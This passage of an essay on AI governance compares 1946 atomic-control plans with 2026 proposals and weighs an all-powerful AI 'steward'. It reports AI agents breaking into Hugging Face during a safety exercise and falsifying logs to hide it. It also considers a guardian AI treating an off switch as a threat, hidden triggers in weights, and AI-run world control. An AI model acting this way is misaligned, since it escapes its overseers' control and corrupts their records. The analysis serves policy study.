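Another item on their list was that accidents with AI could seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a safety exercise. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters, they also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Such accidents are no longer only theoretical, but nobody died in this one, and no AI accident has frightened the public as Hiroshima did.

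Zaidi and Dafoe expected the interests of today's great powers to conflict less than those of Truman and Stalin. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, which supports this view. But the United States and China also restrict each other's access to chips and minerals, so the contrast with 1946 is smaller than it looked.

### Four ways of controlling AI

A Baruch Plan for AI would put the dangerous work under an international body, which would own the largest data centres and be the only one allowed to train models above a set size. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revived the consultants' idea of international control, while admitting that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. They also describe a milder scheme, in which a few states would have advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits.

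International ownership would safeguard AI less well than the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report expected it to safeguard atomic energy. The report relied on the delay between seizing a plant and having enough bombs to matter, but a government that seized a data centre holding a finished model's weights would have the model immediately. The owners could encrypt the weights and divide the keys among several countries, which might restore some delay. The plan would then depend on the encryption and on the people who hold the keys.

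Other researchers want to stop the work altogether. In November 2025 staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs, track chips and forbid some kinds of AI research. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the machinery that such a halt would need, and take most of it from earlier work at the same institute. It includes the following:

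- chips that stop working unless their owner obtains a new licence at intervals;
- a worldwide register of chips, with a record of who holds each one;
- checks on the identity of anyone who buys or rents large amounts of compute;
- quotas on how many advanced chips factories may make.

They admit that some of this hardware is not ready, and they do not claim that governments want it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning. The consultants of 1946 left weapons research to the Authority because they thought a complete ban was dangerous. A treaty that halts AI research needs an answer to the same worry. The obvious answer is to license a small group of researchers, which would bring back part of the Baruch Plan.

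An IAEA for AI would let companies keep their models but would check what the companies do. Belfield's version would start with government institutes that test new models. The institutes would share results, agree on common standards, check that companies met those standards, and eventually audit data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would support this by allowing only countries whose rules the agency had certified to import advanced chips. This plan is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to anything proposed in 1946.

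Critics say that governments disagree about the risks of AI, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed anyway. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the risks, that training needs huge physical buildings, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The reply about buildings is strong for training but weak for models that already exist. The reply about evidence has fared worse. Since Belfield wrote in September 2024, the evidence has become more alarming, but governments still disagree, and Trump has revoked the order that required American companies to report very large training runs to their government.

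The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan suggests another objection to chip controls. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose study Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that rivals will not consider terms fair if those terms lock in one country's lead. By contrast, they think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

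Unequal terms only partly explain why the Baruch Plan failed, since Stalin had already ordered a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also fixed the lead of five countries, and almost every other state signed it. Unequal terms can evidently succeed with countries that do not intend to compete, but China intends to compete, so the objection to such terms applies fully to it. Belfield also imagines the United States and its allies training frontier models together in a few secure facilities, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. In 1946 American planners likewise put their own disarmament last, and Gromyko objected to that.

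The fourth mechanism, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, involves no agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) named it after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would sabotage the project, perhaps by attacking its data centres. If every state expected this, none would try for sole control of the technology.

Despite the name, the logic differs from Brodie's deterrence. Brodie's victim retaliates after an attack that nobody can doubt, whereas the saboteur has to act first, relying on its own intelligence, against a country that has attacked nobody. It must know how close the rival is to finishing, and must succeed before the rival finishes and copies the weights elsewhere. This is closer to the threat Russell wanted to make in 1948, except that both sides could make it. Israel and the United States have done something similar to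 reactors and enrichment plants in Iraq and Iran, but neither of those countries could respond with nuclear weapons, as China could.

Baum and colleagues (2022), also covered in Hatz's review, suggest nearly the reverse, that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure could let rival powers coexist. If they are right, a threat of sabotage against a nuclear state is not very credible.

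### What governments and companies did in 2026

At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. The White House said both leaders had also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

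Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was simpler, because each government already knew what its own missiles were doing.

On 11 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could be difficult. According to Hatz's summary, Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex techniques required a high degree of trust, because each side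 risked revealing sensitive information.

Five days later the United States tightened its chip controls by requiring a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in data centres there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics. Belfield would use the same control over supply to reward countries that regulate AI well, but the November rule's exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters.

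When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His officials had already planned to press the G20, a group of the largest economies, not to create new oversight bodies for AI (Stan, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

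Some of the companies asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, a coordinated pace across the industry and cooperation between governments. On 23 September he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers. Six days later the heads of six companies, including both of theirs, signed a voluntary White House accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors.

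In a post on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise it only as safeguards improve. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), they would base common benchmarks partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

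An agreed limit could provide the plateau that Zaidi and Dafoe found missing. But perplexity depends on the text that the testers choose, while uranium enriched to 93 per cent is the same in every laboratory. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model can do once it has tools. OpenAI said that it lost ground to competitors by pausing its most capable models in September, an example of the transition problem between companies instead of states.

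On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His principles include human control, openness about risks and independent checks on development. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reported, from Politico's interviews, that few people know what form the compact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval.

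### Compared with the offer of 1946

| Plan | Who would own the dangerous work | Who would check | What a violator would face | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | An international authority | Its own staff, in every country | Punishment that no veto could stop | The United States offered it; never adopted |
| Baruch Plan for AI | An international body | The same body | Unsettled | Scholars' proposal |
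| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Nobody, since it would be illegal | Chip tracking and inspectors | Left largely to the member states | Draft by researchers |
| IAEA for AI, with a chip agreement | Companies and states | An agency that audits data centres | Loss of advanced chips | Scholar's proposal |
| Mutual sabotage | Companies and states | Spies | Sabotage | Strategists' proposal |
| US–China incident channel | Companies and states | Each government at home | Nothing | Agreed; details unsettled |
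| White House accord | Companies | Auditors | Nothing in law | Signed |
| OpenAI's limits | Companies | Unsettled | Unsettled | One company's proposal |
| Manchester compact | Companies and states | Independent experts | Unsettled | British proposal |

The steps governments and companies have taken are all near the bottom of the table, and none takes anything away from its owner. Researchers have proposed schemes as ambitious as those of 1946, but no government has. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on the development of frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. If they are right, the main obstacle is political, as it was in 1946 after the Commission's scientists found no technical reason to rule out control.

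The American government's position has also changed. In 1946 it owned the bomb and offered to put it under international control, although many officials made the offer for show. In 2026 it opposes international rules on AI, while some of the companies that own the technology ask for common limits. The companies' motives may be as mixed as those of Truman's officials, since a limit on everyone would also protect the leading companies from being overtaken. One test of their sincerity would be whether they accept inspectors before their rivals do.

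A modest start can still be useful. The Baruch Plan tried to settle everything in one treaty and failed, while the hotline of 1963 was a small step that preceded larger agreements on testing and missiles. But those agreements followed a crisis that had terrified both governments, and the one on long-range missiles came nine years after the hotline. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA.

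Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, believes, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it on the present course. Burnham cited this warning when he announced his plan, and accepted that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

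## AI as the world's guardian, tested against the atomic precedent

Every plan to license, inspect or halt the training of AI would keep people in authority over the machines. A few writers have considered the reverse, giving an AI system authority over the whole world so that it could prevent catastrophes. The case for this starts from the argument that the world needs such an authority, whoever or whatever holds it. That argument closely resembles Einstein's argument for world government.

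### The vulnerable-world argument

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Explaining the danger to other physicists would spread the idea, but they would find it themselves if he kept quiet. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Bostrom expects that among billions of people there would be enough fanatics, extortionists and curious fools to destroy many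 cities. He thinks it is lucky that a real bomb is so hard to make.

His argument has five steps:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
2. People cannot reliably avoid this by giving up research or by becoming more peaceable.
3. The general remedies that remain are policing that stops nearly every dangerous act in advance, and a global authority that can make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict.
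4. Both take years to build, and a dangerous invention may give less warning than that.
5. So the possibility of such an invention is a reason to build both beforehand.

Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every crime, nothing reliably makes governments cooperate when the stakes are high, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if it killed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade.

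| Kind of danger | Bostrom's example | Who would do the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want to destroy cities | Constant monitoring of everyone |
| Attack becomes tempting | Technology that makes it safe to strike first | Governments that fear each other | A global authority that can disarm states |
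| Small harms add up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Huge numbers of people acting for gain or convenience | Regulation in every country, and an authority to stop states opting out |
| An experiment goes wrong | A physics experiment that converts the planet into another form of matter | Scientists who expect no harm | Better risk assessment, perhaps |

The argument has a limit in the last row. Bostrom reserves that category for cases in which even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead, and a world authority could make that mistake as easily as a national government.

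Einstein in effect put the atomic bomb in the second row. Bostrom thinks missile submarines are part of the reason it has not destroyed civilisation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each government would have had a strong reason to attack first. Brodie's answer to Einstein therefore depended on facts that neither man could have known in 1946. We can learn something about nuclear weapons from the peace since then, but much less about whatever people invent next.

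Bostrom does not claim to have proved his vulnerable world hypothesis, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

The step about human motives starts from uncertainty about how many willing people it would take to devastate the world with a new invention. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of people willing to do so would then cover only about 0.3 of the six factors of ten, lowering the chance of devastation by about five percentage points. Bostrom gives 5 or 10 per cent as a plausible reduction in this kind of risk. He expects a change in motives to help more when the danger comes from a handful of governments.

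For policing, he imagines a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He calls it a "freedom tag" so that readers will think of Orwell. AI does most of the watching and picks out suspicious behaviour, and officers at monitoring stations decide how to respond. He estimates that at $140 a person each year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

The argument for monitoring everyone is strongest if a dangerous invention could come from anywhere without warning. If people can tell which fields are risky, narrower controls may be enough. Bostrom suggests starting with some of these, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine for it. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was similarly narrow, covering uranium and almost nothing else.

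### From a world authority to an AI steward

Someone could accept the whole argument and still want people to hold the authority. Bostrom leaves open who should hold it and declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. To argue for an AI steward, one must also claim that human institutions will not do the job in time, that an AI system could do it, and that its builders could make it safe before the danger arrived.

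In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had earlier defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. He suggests that such a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. The minimalist federalists wanted a world government with similarly narrow powers, but with elections.

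The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed one of the first detailed versions of an AI steward. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a vast number of robots. Its built-in goals would include the following:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals or quickly becoming more intelligent;
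- a duty to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do all this;
- a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
- openness to thoughtful people who think it has misinterpreted its goals.

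Goertzel wanted to buy time before the Singularity, the point at which machines far beyond human intelligence transform the world. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He opposed a permanent halt, and he thought a temporary guardian would be easier to build than a vastly superhuman machine that people could trust. He also allowed for a guardian that would prevent the Singularity permanently in a journal article the next year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

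According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making such a guardian safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If so, the plan would save little time, because most of the hard work would have to come first. Goertzel thought a machine that does not rewrite itself would be much easier to make safe, and he saw no reason for it to turn selfish, since greed is a fact about human psychology. But a machine can do harm without being greedy. Presumably nobody told the agents that broke into Hugging Face to do so, or to hide it afterwards. Goertzel admitted he had no perfect way to specify a guardian's goals, and advised learning how it behaved before giving it much power.

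The world constitutions of the 1940s relied on people to correct the government. Voters would elect delegates, courts would hear complaints, the Chicago committee's president would leave after six years, and Grenville Clark expected to add powers by amendment. Goertzel's design has a rough equivalent of each, but builds them into the AI itself. The guardian would avoid acts that a strong majority opposed, but it would have to estimate their opinion itself. It would listen to critics of its interpretation, then decide whether they were right. Its term would be so long that few people would live to see it end, unless the guardian had abolished death. It might also classify a reliable off switch as a technology that threatened its work.

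A majority rule would not protect minorities. A large majority of humanity could approve a measure that everyone in Russia opposed. Much the same prospect made the Soviet government insist on keeping its veto.

### The obstacles of 1946

An AI steward would help most with detection. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had worried about finding enough able inspectors. Software could read every meter, shipping record and satellite image, and additional copies would cost relatively little. A survey of Soviet plants would also have given American bombers a list of targets. An AI could ease that problem by examining everything and telling foreign governments only whether it had found a violation. Bostrom describes a related safeguard called structured transparency, in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates, and officials see only the information they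 need.

Gromyko objected to letting foreigners inspect at all. An AI steward would need sensors inside a country, just as inspectors need entry, and the government would have to trust it to keep the country's secrets. So AI could make detection much easier but leave the question of access largely unresolved.

Baruch's penalties depended on governments that were willing to fight, and his colleague John Hancock doubted that a clear warning would make them act. An AI steward with its own forces would not need to persuade them. But to punish the United States or China, it would have to disable the country's nuclear arsenal before anyone could launch it. If it could do that, nobody could punish the steward or the people who controlled it. A weaker steward would have the same limit as Baruch's penalties in 1946, which could have restrained small states but not the Soviet Union.

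Automatic punishment also makes a mistake more dangerous. A good AI steward might catch more false alarms than officers like Stanislav Petrov did. But every copy of it could miss the same false alarm, and no officer elsewhere would have the authority to question its judgment.

Distrust of the leading state would probably get worse. Gromyko could at least read Baruch's text and point to the clauses he disliked. A rival government that examined an AI steward would find billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably predict from them what the system would do in a crisis. Tests would help, but they might miss a hidden instruction that takes effect only in circumstances the testers had not thought of.

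An offer to share the benefits might not help much. At Reykjavik in 1986, President Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union once they existed. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, and said the Americans would not even share their milking technology. The shield might have made both countries safer, but Gorbachev would have had to rely on his rival to supply it.

An AI steward could offer a new kind of guarantee. Einstein never found a guarantee, other than the veto, that Russia would not be permanently outvoted. A majority could promise not to interfere with a country's economy or form of government and later change its mind. A machine with a fixed instruction never to interfere might keep to it for as long as it ran. If every government could verify the instruction, that would be a better promise than any Baruch could have made, but people cannot yet check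 a complex AI system's goals as they can check the wording of a treaty.

Under an AI steward, the lack of a common community would matter less for keeping order and more for legitimacy. Niebuhr thought a government needs a community because police can deal only with the few who disobey. A steward that watched everyone could deal with far more people, so it could keep order without a community. But it would then be a tyranny, which Niebuhr recognized as an exception to the need for community.

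Barnard and colleagues had hoped that nations running atomic energy together would create habits of cooperation that could spread to other fields and slowly build more community among peoples. A steward that did all the work would remove much of the need for nations to cooperate. Goertzel's supporters could answer that two centuries without war would give people time to become a community in other ways. That is possible, but people who had never had to settle their own disputes might be bad at it when the guardian left.

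The transition would be the most dangerous part. Goertzel accepted that installing his guardian would "sort of" take a world government. Either one party would build it without everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do now. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw the risks. The American, British and Canadian leaders publicly recognised the danger of the bomb in 1945, but this did not lead to an agreement with Stalin.

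The alternative, a steward that one country builds alone, gives its rivals a reason to attack before the steward is ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries compete for a prize worth 1 a year. One will switch on a steward next year, and after that the other cannot insist on any share. If the other fights now, the war costs it 2, and it has a 10 per cent chance of winning the prize for as long as the steward would have lasted.

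- If the steward would last ten years, fighting is worth 10 × 0.1 − 2, or −1. The rival keeps the peace.
- If it would last 200 years, fighting is worth 200 × 0.1 − 2, or 18. The most the leader can hand over before the machine starts is one year's prize, worth 1, so the rival attacks.
- If the rival believed that the steward would give it a tenth of the prize every year, peace would be worth 20 and it would not attack.

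A government that cared little about the distant future would be less tempted to fight. Still, the example shows why rivals would fear a long-lasting steward more than a temporary lead, and how much depends on whether they can believe the steward's promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. An announcement that one country was about to switch on a permanent guardian would surely be among the most destabilising developments.

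### If the plan collapses

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants judged every plan by six criteria. The table applies them to an AI steward that one country builds and runs, and to one whose computers and decryption keys several countries jointly hold.

| Criterion | One country's steward | A steward in several countries' hands |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manageable enforcement | Met, if other countries admit its sensors | Met more easily, since the holders share control of the sensors |
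| (b) Clear danger signals | Good signals about other states, poor ones about the builder | The seizure of a part is a signal, but secret copying is not |
| (c) No country much less secure if the plan fails | Not met | Partly met |
| (d) More than a police force | Met, if it also cures diseases or produces energy | Met in the same way |
| (e) Able to cope with new dangers | Met only if its instructions can change | The same, but the holders must agree on the change |
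| (f) International action and less rivalry | Not met | Partly met, though countries may compete over who holds what |

Criterion (c) is the hardest for a steward to meet. If governments disarm because one country's steward protects them, and it then breaks down, that country still has the engineers, the data centres and whatever the system recorded about other countries' defences. If that country's government instead takes over the steward, its rivals have nothing comparable to seize. Under the 1946 plan, they could have seized plants on their own territory and would have had perhaps a year to use them. A working steward could be used on the day it was seized.

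Dividing the system among several countries would be closer to the consultants' idea of a strategic balance. None of them could run it alone, and the others would notice if one sent troops into its data centre. But a group of holders must have a rule for using the system, and the possible rules lead back to the quarrel of 1946. Take five holders:

- If all five must consent, any holder can block action against itself, which is the veto again.
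- If three are enough, any three can turn the steward against the other two.
- If four are enough, a violator needs one friend to protect it, and a country without friends has no protection.

However many members must agree before the AI steward can act, its power to punish any one of them is the same power that each of them fears. Separate rules for starting and stopping the steward would help against accidents, but a member that broke the agreement would also want to stop it.

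Governments could prepare for the steward's collapse by keeping their own armies and nuclear weapons. If it failed, they would be about as secure as they are now, which would meet criterion (c). But the steward could not compel a country that kept a nuclear arsenal. The more a steward could do against a great power, the worse off everybody would be if it failed. The consultants settled this trade-off by giving their Authority only token guards, and for anyone designing a steward, that may be the wisest part of their plan.

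They also assumed that everyone would notice the collapse, but a steward that had misinterpreted its goals might keep running smoothly for years. Bostrom makes a related point about any singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to follow. None of this can happen under a single authority. He suggests that a good singleton might therefore keep a variety of societies within it.

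### What Bostrom takes from the American monopoly

Bostrom has also used the years from 1945 to 1949 to ask whether a country that gained a decisive lead in AI would use it to create a singleton. He thinks the United States may have had such a lead in nuclear weapons. It could have threatened or attacked every country that tried to build a bomb, as Russell and von Neumann proposed in different ways, or traded its monopoly for a strong international government. He treats the Baruch Plan as a version of the second, gentler course.

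The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to establish a world government. Bostrom attributes this partly to the terrible harm a nuclear war of conquest would have done, and partly to human traits that an AI system might lack. People rarely risk everything they have for a chance to double it, and many follow moral rules whatever the reward for breaking them. Conspirators also have to worry about betrayal, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. A single AI system would not have this problem, and a country with a large enough technological lead might disarm its rivals without killing anyone. Bostrom concludes that a future power with superintelligence would be more likely than the United States was to form a singleton, a single decision-making authority for the whole world.

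The reasoning about costs is sound, but the history gives little support to the conclusion. The United States, the only leading power in the example, declined to impose anything. It offered the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union rejected it, and the United States went on building bombs. The plan would also have left states with their armies, taxes and borders, so by Bostrom's definition it would not have created a singleton.

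The episode is also weak evidence that leading powers hold back, because with so few bombs the United States may never have had a decisive lead. Suppose one person thinks that a country able to impose a world order would do so 80 per cent of the time, and another thinks 20 per cent. If the United States was certainly able, its restraint is four times as likely on the second view. If there was only a one in four chance that it was able, restraint was 80 per cent likely on the first view and 95 per cent likely on the second, so it does little to show which view is right.

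The episode is better evidence of how people argue when they think a lead is about to end. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Russell was considering wars to disarm other countries. Bostrom allows for something similar in his later paper, writing that a superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on the world in an emergency would theoretically satisfy his argument. *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a 2026 forum post, expects one side to gain a lasting military dominance stronger than America's in 2000, and expresses the hope that it will be a coalition that forms peacefully. The other possibilities in the post are a victorious country and a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it was meant to serve.

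### The case for a steward and the case against

The best case for an AI steward is that human institutions have not removed the well-understood danger of nuclear weapons in eighty years. Bostrom estimates that the nuclear powers have spent more than ten trillion dollars on their arsenals, and they still keep them. The next danger might come from people whom no threat can deter. Negotiators need time to explain a plan, answer objections and win over reluctant governments, but Bostrom points out that the world could need protection from a danger soon after seeing it, or even before.

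An AI steward could also keep promises that governments cannot. Much of the trouble in 1946 arose because each side would have been vulnerable at some stage if the other changed its mind. If both could have handed the later stages to a machine they trusted, neither would have had to rely on the other to keep its word. This advantage assumes that the two sides could first agree on the machine.

However, the campaigners of the 1940s were right about the danger but, as far as anyone can now tell, overestimated its urgency. People who believe that catastrophe is close will accept a guardian they would otherwise reject. How much this matters depends on whether waiting would make the guardian safer. Suppose a guardian built today would have a 70 per cent chance of turning out well, one built after twenty more years of research and negotiation would have a 90 per cent chance, and a catastrophe in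 the meantime would make it impossible to build one at all.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe without a steward | Chance of a good outcome if people build it now | Chance if they wait twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 88% |
| 1% | 70% | 74% |
| 5% | 70% | 32% |

Someone who accepted the risk estimate in the bottom row would build the steward at once. Many people in 1945 would have put the risk of atomic war at least that high, and the record since then suggests they would have been wrong. If they had founded a world federation on that belief, its members could have amended the constitution or reduced its powers when the estimate changed. A steward strongly inhibited from changing its own goals would have held them to their 1945 estimate for up to two centuries.
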